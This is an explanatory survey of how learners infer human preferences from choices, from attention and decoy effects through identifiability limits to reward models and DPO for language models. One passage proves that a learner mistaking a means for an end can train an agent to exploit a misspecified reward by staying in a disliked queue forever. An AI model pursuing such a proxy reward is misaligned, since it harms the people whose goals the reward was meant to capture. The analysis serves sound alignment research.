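This model can describe Alice correctly, but her choices between lemon and vanilla don't determine its parameters. The gap must be 1 if she notices vanilla 20% of the time, and 0 if she notices it 29% of the time. Any gap above −1.8 fits her choices equally well with a suitable value of γ. If the learner puts no restriction on attention, it can explain every choice by assuming she noticed only the option she chose, so her choices provide no information about her preferences.

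Cattaneo and colleagues propose the mild restriction that removing an option never makes Alice less likely to consider any particular group of the remaining options. Suppose the shop stops selling chocolate cupcakes and she then takes lemon *less* often. Removing the chocolate ones cannot have reduced how often she takes lemon on visits when she would have overlooked them. The drop must come from visits when she would have considered both and taken lemon, so she prefers lemon to chocolate. The learner can infer this without knowing how her attention works. But it needs many choices from overlapping sets, and it learns nothing about the pair if she doesn't take lemon less often.

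Prices provide another way to separate attention from taste. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) use the fact that a fully attentive customer cares only about price differences. If her current insurance plan becomes $100 more expensive, she should be as likely to switch as if every rival plan became $100 cheaper. An inattentive customer may notice the increase in her own bill but not the rivals' discounts.

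As an invented example, suppose 30% of customers compare plans each year, half of those switch, and $100 is worth 1 unit of utility. If all rivals cut their prices by $100, customers who compare switch with probability 0.73, so 22% of all customers leave. If the current plan instead raises its price by $100 and this prompts 50% of customers to compare, 37% leave. The two percentages would be equal under full attention, so the difference between them is evidence about attention.

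Abaluck and Adams-Prassl prove that such differences are enough to recover both preferences and consideration probabilities in two widely used types of model. They tested the method in a laboratory, where people chose repeatedly from subsets of ten goods. The method accurately recovered people's preferences and how often each good had been available, without using the data on availability. This tests the statistics well, but a good that is missing from the list is a simpler case than one that a distracted shopper overlooks.

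The distinction also matters for policy. More than 90% of people in Medicare Part D, the US programme for prescription drug insurance, stay in the same plan from year to year. Moving them to a cheaper plan could save them money if they stay because they never looked at the alternatives. If they stay because switching is a burden, the move would not help, and attentive people would switch back. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl found a lot of inattention, but also that getting used to a new plan is a real burden. They estimate that moving everyone would bring almost no benefit on average, while moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits.

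*Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) reports an experiment that varied how much effort it took to consider the options. The options people considered changed with the effort required, but the data were consistent with stable preferences. A learner could therefore apply preferences learned in one shop to another, as long as it estimated separately for each shop which options people consider.

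People can also overlook the consequences of an option. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a short-sighted person who looks only a few steps ahead, so she heads for a nearby reward and misses a better one farther away. A learner that assumes a softmax choice between complete routes infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one. Across the biases studied, wrongly assuming the softmax rule impaired learning far more than the differences between the biases did.

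### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Even if Alice notices everything, an option she doesn't choose may affect how she compares the others. Luce's axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), rules this out by keeping the odds between any two options, x and y, the same in every set. The softmax rule implies IIA because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels:

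$$\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(y\mid A)}=\frac{e^{u(x)}}{e^{u(y)}}=e^{u(x)-u(y)}$$

A new option must therefore take the same fraction of picks from each existing option. If it takes a third of Alice's lemon picks, it also takes a third of her vanilla picks.

If a person can pick several options, a similar condition requires the odds of picking one set over another to stay the same when the plate changes. The threshold model satisfies this condition. The Pareto rule doesn't, because Alice keeps the plain cupcake when it's offered with the rich one but drops it when the balanced one is added.

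IIA fails most clearly when one option duplicates another. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between the car and the bus, so she takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a second, identical bus. She still takes the car half the time and divides her other trips between the two buses. The softmax rule predicts that she takes each of the three options a third of the time.

She takes the car twice as often as either bus when choosing from the larger set. A learner trained only on these choices infers that the car is better by ln 2, about 0.69, although she is indifferent between the car and a bus. With ten identical buses, the inferred gap would be ln 10, about 2.3. When the company goes back to one bus, the learner trained on two will predict that she takes the car 67% of the time, but she will take it only 50% of the time.

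The softmax rule wrongly treats the noise in each bus's score as independent, so adding a second bus gives a second chance of a high score. But if she doesn't feel like taking a bus today, both buses' scores drop by the same amount.

### Counting similar options together

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct the softmax rule by dividing each option's weight by the number of similar options in the set. If s(x, y) is the similarity between two options, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, their rule is

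$$P(x\mid A)\propto\frac{e^{u(x)}}{\sum_{y\in A}s(x,y)}$$

The sum includes x itself, so the car has a count of 1 and each of the two identical buses has a count of 2. With equal utilities, the weights are 1, ½ and ½, and the traveller takes the car half the time, as she should. If the buses instead have a similarity of 0.5, each has a count of 1.5 and she takes the car 43% of the time.

To test this, Bobu and colleagues asked one group of people to choose between a route to the left of an obstacle and an equally long route to the right. This group chose the left route 47.5% of the time. A second group saw the same two routes plus two more on the right. The softmax rule predicts that the left route's share should fall to 23%, while the corrected rule predicts no change. The actual share was 41%, much closer to the corrected rule's prediction. But the second group had only 37 people, too few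 to tell whether the extra routes had no effect or a moderate one.

Duplicates are a serious problem for robots that learn from demonstrated routes, because the person chooses from a continuous range in which nearly every route has others very similar to it. The robot can't list them all, so it compares the demonstration with a random sample. Under the softmax rule, it learns too little from a route with many similar alternatives in the sample, and too much from one with few.

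In another experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. Bobu and colleagues repeated the inference with different random samples of routes and checked whether the conclusions agreed. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, the corrected rule gave more consistent conclusions from a single demonstration with samples of up to 100 routes. With 300 or more, the two rules were equally consistent. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the softmax rule was more consistent. Consistency is also a weak test, because the conclusions could agree and still be wrong, and nobody knew the participants' true utilities to check them against.

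In the simulations, where the utilities were known, the corrected rule and the softmax rule each inferred them better than the other when the demonstrations came from that same rule. The correction therefore helps only if people group similar options together. The correction also depends on the features the robot uses to measure similarity. A robot that compares buses by colour would treat a red bus and a blue bus as different kinds of transport.

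### Near-duplicate answers from many people

Duplicate answers can matter even when people compare only two answers at a time, which is how developers of language models usually collect comparisons. If everyone had the same utilities and followed the softmax rule, duplicates would do little harm. But when people disagree, a model with a single utility for each answer has to combine their views. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, use the fact that the standard method then ranks answers by their average win rate against the others in the data. Adding copies of one answer changes that average.

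For example, suppose people compare three descriptions of Paris, about romance, art and food. Among them, 70% rank romance first, art second and food third. The other 30% rank art first, food second and romance third. Here are the win rates before and after someone adds a second, nearly identical description of the food:

| Description | Win rate with one food description | With two |
|---|---|---|
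| Romance | 70% | 70% |
| Art | 65% | 77% |

Everyone prefers art to food, so art gains another opponent that it always beats. It overtakes romance although nobody has changed their mind.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy of an answer can substantially change the standard method's scores. They fix this by weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the set, so near-copies divide one region between them. In the example, if each food description gets half a vote, art's win rate returns to 65%. They prove that with these weights, adding a close enough copy barely changes any score.

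They also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris written by a language model, with the same model playing three types of reader. Under the standard method, romance had the highest average score until they added near-copies, after which art had the highest. With the weights, adding near-copies barely changed the averages. The test shows that the problem can occur, but it doesn't measure how often, because it used artificial readers and a deliberately unbalanced set of answers.

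There are reasons to expect developers to misjudge the option set with real data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that language models tend to produce the same few answers in many wordings. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect. The number of paraphrases often depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the answers, which has nothing to do with what people prefer. The weights solve this only if the developer has a good measure of similarity. Two medical answers could differ only by the word "not", and most measures based on wording would treat them as near-copies.

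### Decoys and compromises

Similar options don't always compete with each other. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions*, describe three ways in which a new option C can change the choice between A and B:

- **Similarity effect:** C resembles B and takes more picks from B than from A, as with the second bus.
- **Attraction effect:** C resembles B but is slightly worse, which makes B *more* popular compared with A. In this case C is called a decoy.
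- **Compromise effect:** C is extreme, which makes B look like a reasonable middle choice.

In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked one group of people to choose between two Minolta cameras, and half chose each. A second group could also choose a third, much more expensive camera, and 22% took the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. A softmax learner would infer from the first group that the two original cameras are equally good, and from the second that the more expensive of those two is better by 0.95.

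In a random utility model, adding an option cannot raise the probability of choosing another, whatever the noise, because the new option can only take choices away from the existing ones. The middle camera's share rose from 50% to 57% when the most expensive camera was added, but with about a hundred people in each group, that rise could be chance. The cheapest camera lost more than half its buyers, which is stronger evidence against fixed tastes. Fixed tastes could explain that loss only if most people who wanted the most expensive camera would otherwise have bought the cheapest, which seems unlikely.

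The attraction effect has proved less reliable. In 2014, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce it, of which only 11 clearly worked. That year, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it when they described quality with numbers, but mostly not when people could judge quality from pictures. A decoy is therefore more likely to distort answers to a questionnaire with price and quality scores than to distort Alice's choice of a cupcake she can see.

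Where these effects do occur, they may not be mistakes. A shopper who knows little about cameras can learn what a serious camera costs from the range on display. That may change her estimate of the middle camera's value, and the learner would be wrong to treat the change as a bias.

### The price of a utility that depends on the set

A model can allow for any of these effects by letting the utility of an option depend on the rest of the set. Pfannschmidt and colleagues propose two ways to do this. The first gives each option x its own utility U₀(x) and adds the average of a correction U₁(x, y) for every other option y in the set A:

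$$U(x,A)=U_0(x)+\frac{1}{|A|-1}\sum_{y\in A,\,y\neq x}U_1(x,y)$$

In one example, options a and b have individual utilities of −0.8 and −0.7. When the set also contains c, the corrections bring the totals to 0.2 for a and −0.1 for b, so the model chooses a. When d replaces c, the totals are −0.2 for a and 0 for b, so the model chooses b.

The second approach averages the features of all the options in the set and scores each option against that average. Pfannschmidt and colleagues prove that, with suitable functions, this approach can reproduce any pattern of choices from finite sets. The first approach can't, because it scores each option against the others only one at a time.

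Neural networks for both approaches did far better than simpler models on artificial tasks that depend on the whole set. When the task was to find the handwritten digit that appeared only once among ten, both networks were right more than 90% of the time, while a neural network that scored each digit separately did poorly. On real choices, such as which sushi people liked best and which hotels they booked, the improvements were small. Either the other options have little effect on these choices, or the networks didn't capture that effect.

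The learner can also get better at predicting Alice's choices without learning what she values. In the first approach, it can't assume that U₀ is her real utility and the corrections are distortions, because different versions of U₀ can give the same predictions. Suppose we add 1 to U₀(a) and subtract 1 from each correction for a. The average correction also falls by 1, so a's total stays the same in every set. In the example, this raises a's own utility from −0.8 to 0.2, which puts it above b's −0.7 without changing any prediction. Pfannschmidt and colleagues prove that U₀ can be any function, so no amount of choice data could reveal it.

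The second approach can reproduce any choices, so no choices can count as evidence against it. If Alice takes lemon over vanilla today, the model can fit her choice with a utility that applies only to today's plate. The prior or the structure of the network then determines what it predicts for the next plate. A model that doesn't restrict which options she notices has the same problem, because any choice fits if she saw only the option she took.

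A learner can instead keep the softmax rule and test it by offering the same two options both alone and with a third. Detecting a shift as large as the one caused by the second bus, at about two standard errors, would take roughly 70 choices between the car and a particular bus in each condition. Few people will answer the same question 140 times, so researchers usually combine answers from many people. But IIA can then fail because people's preferences differ. If half the travellers always drive and the other half always take whichever bus comes first, the shares are again one half, one quarter and one quarter, even though no traveller is indifferent between the car and the bus.

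## What choices cannot reveal

Travellers who are indifferent between car and bus, and who treat two buses as one option, can produce the same shares of car and bus trips as a mix of committed drivers and committed bus riders. Surveying more travellers in the same way would not show which explanation is right. In statistics, data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of such data would determine it. Choices do not identify several things a learner might want to know about a person. Some of these gaps are harmless, but others could lead a learner to pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

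### The size of a preference

Error-free choices reveal only the order of Alice's utilities. Random errors make the gaps between them measurable, but adding 5 to every utility would leave the probability of each choice the same. Modellers therefore add a constraint, such as requiring the utilities to sum to zero. As *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains, this works only if the comparisons connect all the options. If Alice compares cupcakes only with cupcakes and teas only with teas, her utility for every tea could be 100 higher without changing her choice probabilities.

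The measured gaps also depend on how the noise combines with utility. In the softmax model, each cupcake's score is its utility plus Gumbel noise, u + v. Suppose instead that Alice's real utility is e^u and the noise multiplies it by e^v. The score is then e^(u + v), which ranks the cupcakes in the same order as u + v. Alice therefore makes the same choice from any plate under both models, so her choices cannot show which is right.

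| Cupcake | Utility if noise is added | Utility if noise multiplies | Chance of being picked from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| Middle | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| Worst | 0 | 1 | 0.090 |

In the first model, the step from worst to middle is as large as the step from middle to best. In the second, the upper step is 2.7 times as large as the lower one. The difference matters if a learner has to decide whether Alice would swap the middle cupcake for a coin flip between the other two. In the first model, the flip is worth 1 on average, the same as the middle cupcake. In the second, the flip is worth 4.19 on average and the middle cupcake only 2.72. Alice's own choices between such gambles would distinguish the two models, but only if she judges gambles by their average utility.

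Choices also can't show which of two people cares more. If one person's utilities and noise scale are both twice the other's, their choice probabilities will still be the same.

### Which utility is which

Exchanging the labels of Alice's hidden utilities for every option is harmless for predictions, but under the Pareto rule a learner can also exchange them for only some of the options. In this invented example, the pairs of numbers are taste and softness:

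| Cupcake | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon | (6, 5) | (6, 5) |
| Cherry | (5, 6) | (5, 6) |
| Oat | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Bran | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |

If Alice makes no errors, she makes the same choices in both versions. She keeps both lemon and cherry, rejects oat and bran whenever lemon or cherry is on the plate, and keeps both oat and bran when they are the only options. Her grandfather, who cares about only one of the two qualities, picks cherry over lemon. He should then pick bran over oat in version 1, but oat over bran in version 2.

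Alice's random errors differ between the versions, but they are rare in both. With a noise scale of 1, she chooses oat over lemon about once in 16,000 choices in version 1 and once in 740 in version 2. A learner would need thousands of choices between two cupcakes of very different quality to notice the difference. It would do better to find out directly what the grandfather thinks of oat and bran.

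### Utilities that rise and fall together

A traveller's utilities for two identical buses are correlated because her mood affects both in the same way. A probit model can represent this with a joint normal distribution over the utilities, which has an average for each option and a correlation for each pair.

Comparisons of two options reveal surprisingly little about the correlations. If the car and the two buses have the same average utility, people choose each option in every pair half the time, whatever the correlations are. They behave differently when all three are available. With equal variances, the model gives:

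| Choice | All utilities independent | Buses correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Either option from any pair | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Car from all three | 0.333 | 0.450 |
| Each bus from all three | 0.333 | 0.275 |

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that the problem also arises when the averages differ. For any such model with at least three options, infinitely many others give the same probability for every pair. This is plausible because a model of three options has four unknowns, even after fixing the overall level and scale, but the three pairs supply only three numbers. Each number is the average gap between two options divided by the spread of that gap.

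Best-of-three choices supply the missing information. The probability of the complete ranking i, j, k is how often people prefer j to k minus how often they pick j from i, j and k. This is because someone who prefers j to k either likes j best of the three or puts i above j, which gives the ranking i, j, k.

For three options, the proof represents each person's utilities as a point in a plane, since only the differences between utilities matter. Three lines through the centre divide the plane into six slices, one for each ranking, and the probability of a ranking is the share of the population in its slice. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues stretch the plane to make the cloud of people round, then recover the cloud's distance from each line and the angles between the lines. These determine the cloud's original shape, and therefore the averages and correlations. For more than three options, they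 combine the results for each set of three, using the pairs of options that the sets share.

Even then, the correlations are known only after removing anything common to all the options, because if a good mood raises all of a person's utilities by the same amount, it never affects her choices.

The number of rankings needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and provably no method can do much better. However, the guarantee also depends on the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. Halving that probability multiplies the number of rankings the guarantee requires by about 17 million. This is a worst-case bound, so a real learner may need far fewer.

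In their experiments, the models saw how a person ranked four options and predicted which of two others she preferred. The table shows typical accuracy:

| Data | Softmax | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal averages | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Simulated, different averages | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Sushi rankings | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Ratings of popular Netflix films | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

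In the first row, all the useful information is in the correlations, and the model trained on pairs does no better than guessing. On real data, the gain over softmax is small or absent because some sushi and some films are more popular than others. The probit model trained on pairs does worse than softmax on this data, and in the simulations it also estimated correlations that did not exist.

Correlations matter more for choosing a menu. Fatty tuna and ordinary tuna are both popular, so the softmax model recommended both for a two-item menu. The best-of-three model replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides people but tends to appeal to those who don't like tuna. More people found their favourite sushi on this menu.

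### Whose preferences are in the pool?

Many data sets combine single answers from people whom the learner can't tell apart. Suppose half of them choose answer x and half choose y. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that this split fits three very different populations:

| Population | Same person gives a different answer next time | Declines if allowed to |
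|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer x, half firmly prefer y | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so all flip a coin | 50% | 100% |

A learner could average out the noise in the first case, give different people different answers in the second, and ask a better question in the third. With only one forced answer per person, it can't tell which of these responses is right.

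A learner can isolate lasting disagreement by asking the same people the same question again, and can estimate how many have no preference by letting them decline to choose. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the learner needs both kinds of data when all three causes are present in a population. They tested this only on simulated people who fit their assumptions. Real people may remember their earlier answers, and the kidney study found that many people who flip a coin do lean toward one option.

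Asking about other pairs doesn't always help either. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give the example of a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite utilities of the other half. For every pair, the two groups cancel out and the total is 50–50, just as if everyone were indifferent. With utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for one group and 0, 2 and 4 for the other, the softmax rule gives the following results for a choice from all three:

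| Option | Two opposite groups | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Second | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Only choices from a larger set can show that the middle option is nobody's favourite. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which shows that one choice per person from three or more options can identify the whole mix of preferences in a population. The theorem requires that utilities are weighted sums of known features, that those features vary enough, and that the options don't depend on who is choosing. It also excludes populations in which extreme preferences are too common.

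A learner can identify a person's weights by collecting her choices from many varied pairs of options. But the person has to answer at least as many questions as there are features, and a realistic model of chatbot answers may have thousands of features.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that pooled choices from pairs identify both sets of utilities and the size of each group for almost all populations, provided there are exactly two types of people and at least five options. Five options provide ten pair probabilities to determine nine unknowns, but four options provide only six for seven unknowns. The population with two equally sized groups with opposite preferences is one of the exceptions. A population close to an exception could still require an enormous amount of data, and a learner rarely knows that there are exactly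 two types.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the advantage of three options over two on simulated people, each with one of three personalities, two of which were opposites. Each person answered one question. Their method sorted the people into types and trained a separate language model for each type. For the two opposite personalities, the best model's accuracy in predicting choices rose from 52% and 55% with pairs to 58% for both with sets of three. For the third personality, it fell from 65% to 63%. Even with three options, accuracy remained below that of models trained with the personalities known, which scored between 71% and 77%.

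### What response times add

Pooled choices also don't determine the population's average utility, which may be all a developer cares about. Suppose 90% of people prefer x to y by 0.5 and the other 10% prefer y by 10. Under the logistic rule, the population chooses x 56% of the time, although y is better on average by 0.55. The population would also choose x 56% of the time if everyone preferred x by 0.24. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous choices can't reveal the average utility in general. Standard training instead favours answers with a high average win rate, which gives no extra weight to a minority with strong preferences.

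How long people take to answer can reveal the strength of their preferences. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary b in favour of one option or −b in favour of the other. The evidence drifts at a speed equal to her utility gap v. She picks the first option with probability

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}$$

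This is the logistic rule again, and it depends only on the product of b and v. A quick decider with a strong preference therefore makes the same choices as a careful one with a weak preference, but their response times differ:

| Person | Boundary b | Gap v | Picks the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, strong preference | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Careful, weak preference | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 3.05 |

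Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, assume that everyone has the same boundary but different utility gaps. They weight each choice according to its response time. With a boundary of 1, a choice at time 0.25 counts as a utility gap of 3, one at time 0.5 as a gap of 1, one at time 1 as 0.16, and one at time 2 as almost nothing. These are poor estimates for any individual, but the paper proves that their average is correct for the population, whatever mix of people it contains. The learner can estimate the boundary from how rarely people answer very fast.

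The method therefore needs only one answer per person and no names. In simulations, its error kept shrinking as the number of answers grew, while the error of a learner that used only choices levelled off.

Echenique and colleagues also used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They estimated the average weights on money and delay from anonymous samples, and compared them with the average of weights fitted to each person separately. A score of 1 means that the two sets of weights are in the same proportion. The response-time method scored about 0.998 and the choice-only method about 0.994. Both scores are very good, so this test shows only a small benefit from using response times.

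The weak point is the assumption that everyone has the same boundary. If careful people also tend to have different tastes from other people, a learner that assumes this will mistake their caution for indifference and give their tastes too little weight. Someone comparing two long chatbot answers may also spend most of her time reading, and that time is weak evidence of her preferences.

### Beliefs mixed with values

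A person who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy them, or may dislike them but believe they will keep her healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. The assistant can't tell from her choice which case it is in. Compared with ice cream, vegetables might be worth 2 more to her for taste and no more for health, or 1 less for taste and 3 more for health. The total gap is 2 either way, so under the logistic rule she picks vegetables 88% of the time.

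The problem is common when people judge short clips of a robot's behaviour, because they also consider what will happen after the clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot that should reach a treasure quickly, where each step reduces its reward by 1. One clip shows a single step to the left edge of a grid, and another shows two steps towards the treasure. A person who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers the second clip. A person who thinks the robot will leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, prefers the first. Both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly, so their choices differ only because of their beliefs about the grid.

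The most common model ignores these beliefs. It adds up the rewards within each clip, so the shorter clip, with a total of −1, should always beat the longer one, with −2. Another model compares each step with the best possible one but assumes that the person's beliefs are correct. If she wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, a learner that uses the grid's true layout will infer that she values something on the left.

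Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its rewards r plus the value V that the person expects from its final state onwards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and T is the length of the clip. Her beliefs affect only V, so they can be wrong without distorting r. The learner can separate r from V because V counts once, at the end of the clip, while r counts at every step. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels out and her choice depends only on the rewards along the way.

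If a reward function r and a value function V together explain all of a person's choices between clips, then r provably ranks complete futures correctly. The proof assumes that rewards can express her goals and that she imagines the future in the same way for every clip. Her picture of the future can be mistaken but has to be consistent, so the theorem doesn't apply if she is optimistic about one clip and pessimistic about another that ends in the same state.

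A learner that skips this separation may treat a means as an end. Marklund and colleagues prove that this can be disastrous in a world with only three states. In an invented version of such a world, an agent spends about 1,000 steps in a waiting room, where the reward is 0. It can then join a queue, where the reward is −1 per step, and move on to a prize with a reward of 100, after which it returns to the waiting room. The best plan is to go through the queue once per cycle, which gives an average reward of about 0.1 per step.

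Suppose the learner notices that people are pleased to reach the queue and gives it a reward of 5. An agent trained on this reward can get 5 per step by staying in the queue forever, but only about 0.1 per step by collecting the prize. People then lose 1 per step, the worst possible result. Any reward for queueing above about 0.1 would have the same effect, so an error that is tiny compared with the prize of 100 is enough to cause it.

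Standard methods can easily make this mistake. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point and consider the future, a learner that ignores V will learn V and treat it as the reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of V and the reward. The severe outcome depends on the real goal being rarely reachable and on the agent being able to stay indefinitely at a stepping stone that people dislike. Marklund and colleagues expect this outcome in more realistic settings too, but their proof covers only the three-state example.

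### Values or mistakes?

Every likelihood so far assumes that Alice is more likely to pick a cupcake if it has a higher utility. Without this assumption, we can't tell from her choices which cupcakes she likes. Under the softmax rule, each cupcake has weight e^(u/σ), which stays the same if we reverse the signs of both the utilities and the noise scale σ. An Alice who likes butter and usually picks the best cupcake therefore makes the same choices as an Alice who hates butter and usually picks the worst.

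Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this argument for behaviour in general. They separate a person's values from her "planner", the rule that turns values into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any values, some planner produces that behaviour from those values. To prove this, they choose a planner that ignores values and always produces the observed behaviour.

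Here are four explanations that fit everything Alice does:

| Values | Planner |
|---|---|
| She likes butter | Usually picks the best cupcake, with some slips |
| She hates butter | Usually picks the worst cupcake, with some slips |
| She values everything equally | Follows a fixed habit |
| She values doing exactly what she does at each moment | Always picks the best action |

More observations can't help, because the argument holds even if the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Acting cautiously can't rule out a large loss either, because whatever the learner does, some values compatible with the person's behaviour make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

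When several explanations fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the values and the planner. Any complete explanation has to generate Alice's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The last two rows of the table need only a few more lines of code than this minimum, so they are among the simplest explanations. The second row is as simple as the first, because reversing two signs takes very little code.

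They argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify exactly where Alice errs. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of her values has to include such details, along with many debatable judgments about what counts as a mistake. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation has the shortest code. But in any language that can express "the opposite" briefly, the reversed explanation would still be about as simple as the sensible one.

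Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning values. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A learner could start with a few of these. Assuming that Alice chooses better than chance rules out the explanation in which she hates butter. Assuming that her tastes don't depend on the time of day or on tiny details of the situation makes it hard to claim that she wanted the result of every slip.

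Modest assumptions don't settle every case, though. When the baker swapped the lemon and vanilla cupcakes, Alice's choices showed how much position influenced her, but not whether that influence was a bias. She might prefer not to reach across the table. Calling the influence a mistake is a further judgment about what she ought to care about, even if most people would agree with it.

Other evidence can help, but it also needs assumptions. Alice could say that she hates butter, take longer over some choices, or regret a purchase. These are also behaviour, and a planner that makes her lie about butter would explain her statement even if she likes it. The learner therefore has to assume that what she says usually reflects what she wants. This seems safer than assuming that all her choices do, but people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

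Sometimes a learner needs only to predict choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) starts from the probability that people prefer one answer to another and doesn't assume that hidden utilities produced it. If the softmax rule is wrong, fitting it still finds the closest softmax approximation to those probabilities. A shop deciding how many buttery cupcakes to stock can use this approximation to predict choices without knowing whether its customers like butter or try to avoid it and fail.

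An assistant that chooses for Alice can either copy her choices, including her mistakes, or try to do better. To do better, it needs to know which of her choices were mistakes. Her purchases are equally consistent with her liking butter and with her hating it, but the assistant should make opposite choices of cupcake in the two cases.

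## Choices among responses in training language models

Developers of language models infer utilities from choices on a large scale. The options are responses to a prompt, the person choosing is usually a paid labeller or a user, and the inferred utilities affect how the finished model answers everyone else.

### From a choice to a training signal

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a labeller sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. In its example, a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One response apologises and promises a new date. The other tells the student to say she was busy, because professors have to deal with it. The labeller prefers the first, so developers call it "chosen" and the second "rejected".

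A reward model then learns a score r(x, y) for each response y to a prompt x, and this score serves as the utility in the logistic rule for pairs.

Finally, the developer trains the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. The best trade-off between the two has a simple form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

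Here π is the trained model's probability of writing the response, π_ref is the starting model's, and β is the strength of the penalty. If one response scores 1 higher than another and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by 7.4.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, rearranges this formula so that a response's score is β log(π/π_ref), which measures how much more likely the model has become to write that response. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, compare seven training methods and list the logistic rule as the choice model for four of them, including both of these.

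### What "chosen" and "rejected" mean

According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), the major companies employ teams of full-time annotators to compare pairs of responses. The paper explores having ordinary users click on the response they prefer of two instead, but nobody checks how carefully they choose.

Often no person chooses among the responses. In experiments for *AIR* (2025), a model scored four responses to each instruction one at a time, and the researchers used the scores to form pairs. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, note that many academic studies keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The "rejected" response in such a pair is therefore the worst of several.

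When a labeller chooses between two responses, her choice shows which response beat the rejected one. The same is true when she picks the single best of five, since the other four all lost to that one. But if she may keep several, each rejected response lost to at least one of those she kept, and her choice doesn't show which.

Splitting a labeller's choice of several responses into pairs can record preferences she doesn't have. Suppose she wants answers to be both thorough and short. She keeps a very thorough answer and a balanced one, and rejects a third that is worse than the balanced one in both respects. A program that pairs every chosen response with every rejected one will record that she prefers the thorough answer to the third. She may not, because the third may be much shorter.

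### Rankings of four to nine responses

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. To collect comparisons faster, the team asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts in the training set produced between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

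When the team shuffled all these pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in up to eight pairs. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together and dividing their total loss by the number of pairs. The reward model then had to process each response only once, and it predicted new comparisons much better.

The division gives a ranking of nine responses the same weight as a ranking of four, which is too little. If the responses are equally good and labellers follow the Plackett-Luce model, a ranking of four carries about as much information as 4 separate comparisons, and a ranking of nine about as much as 12.

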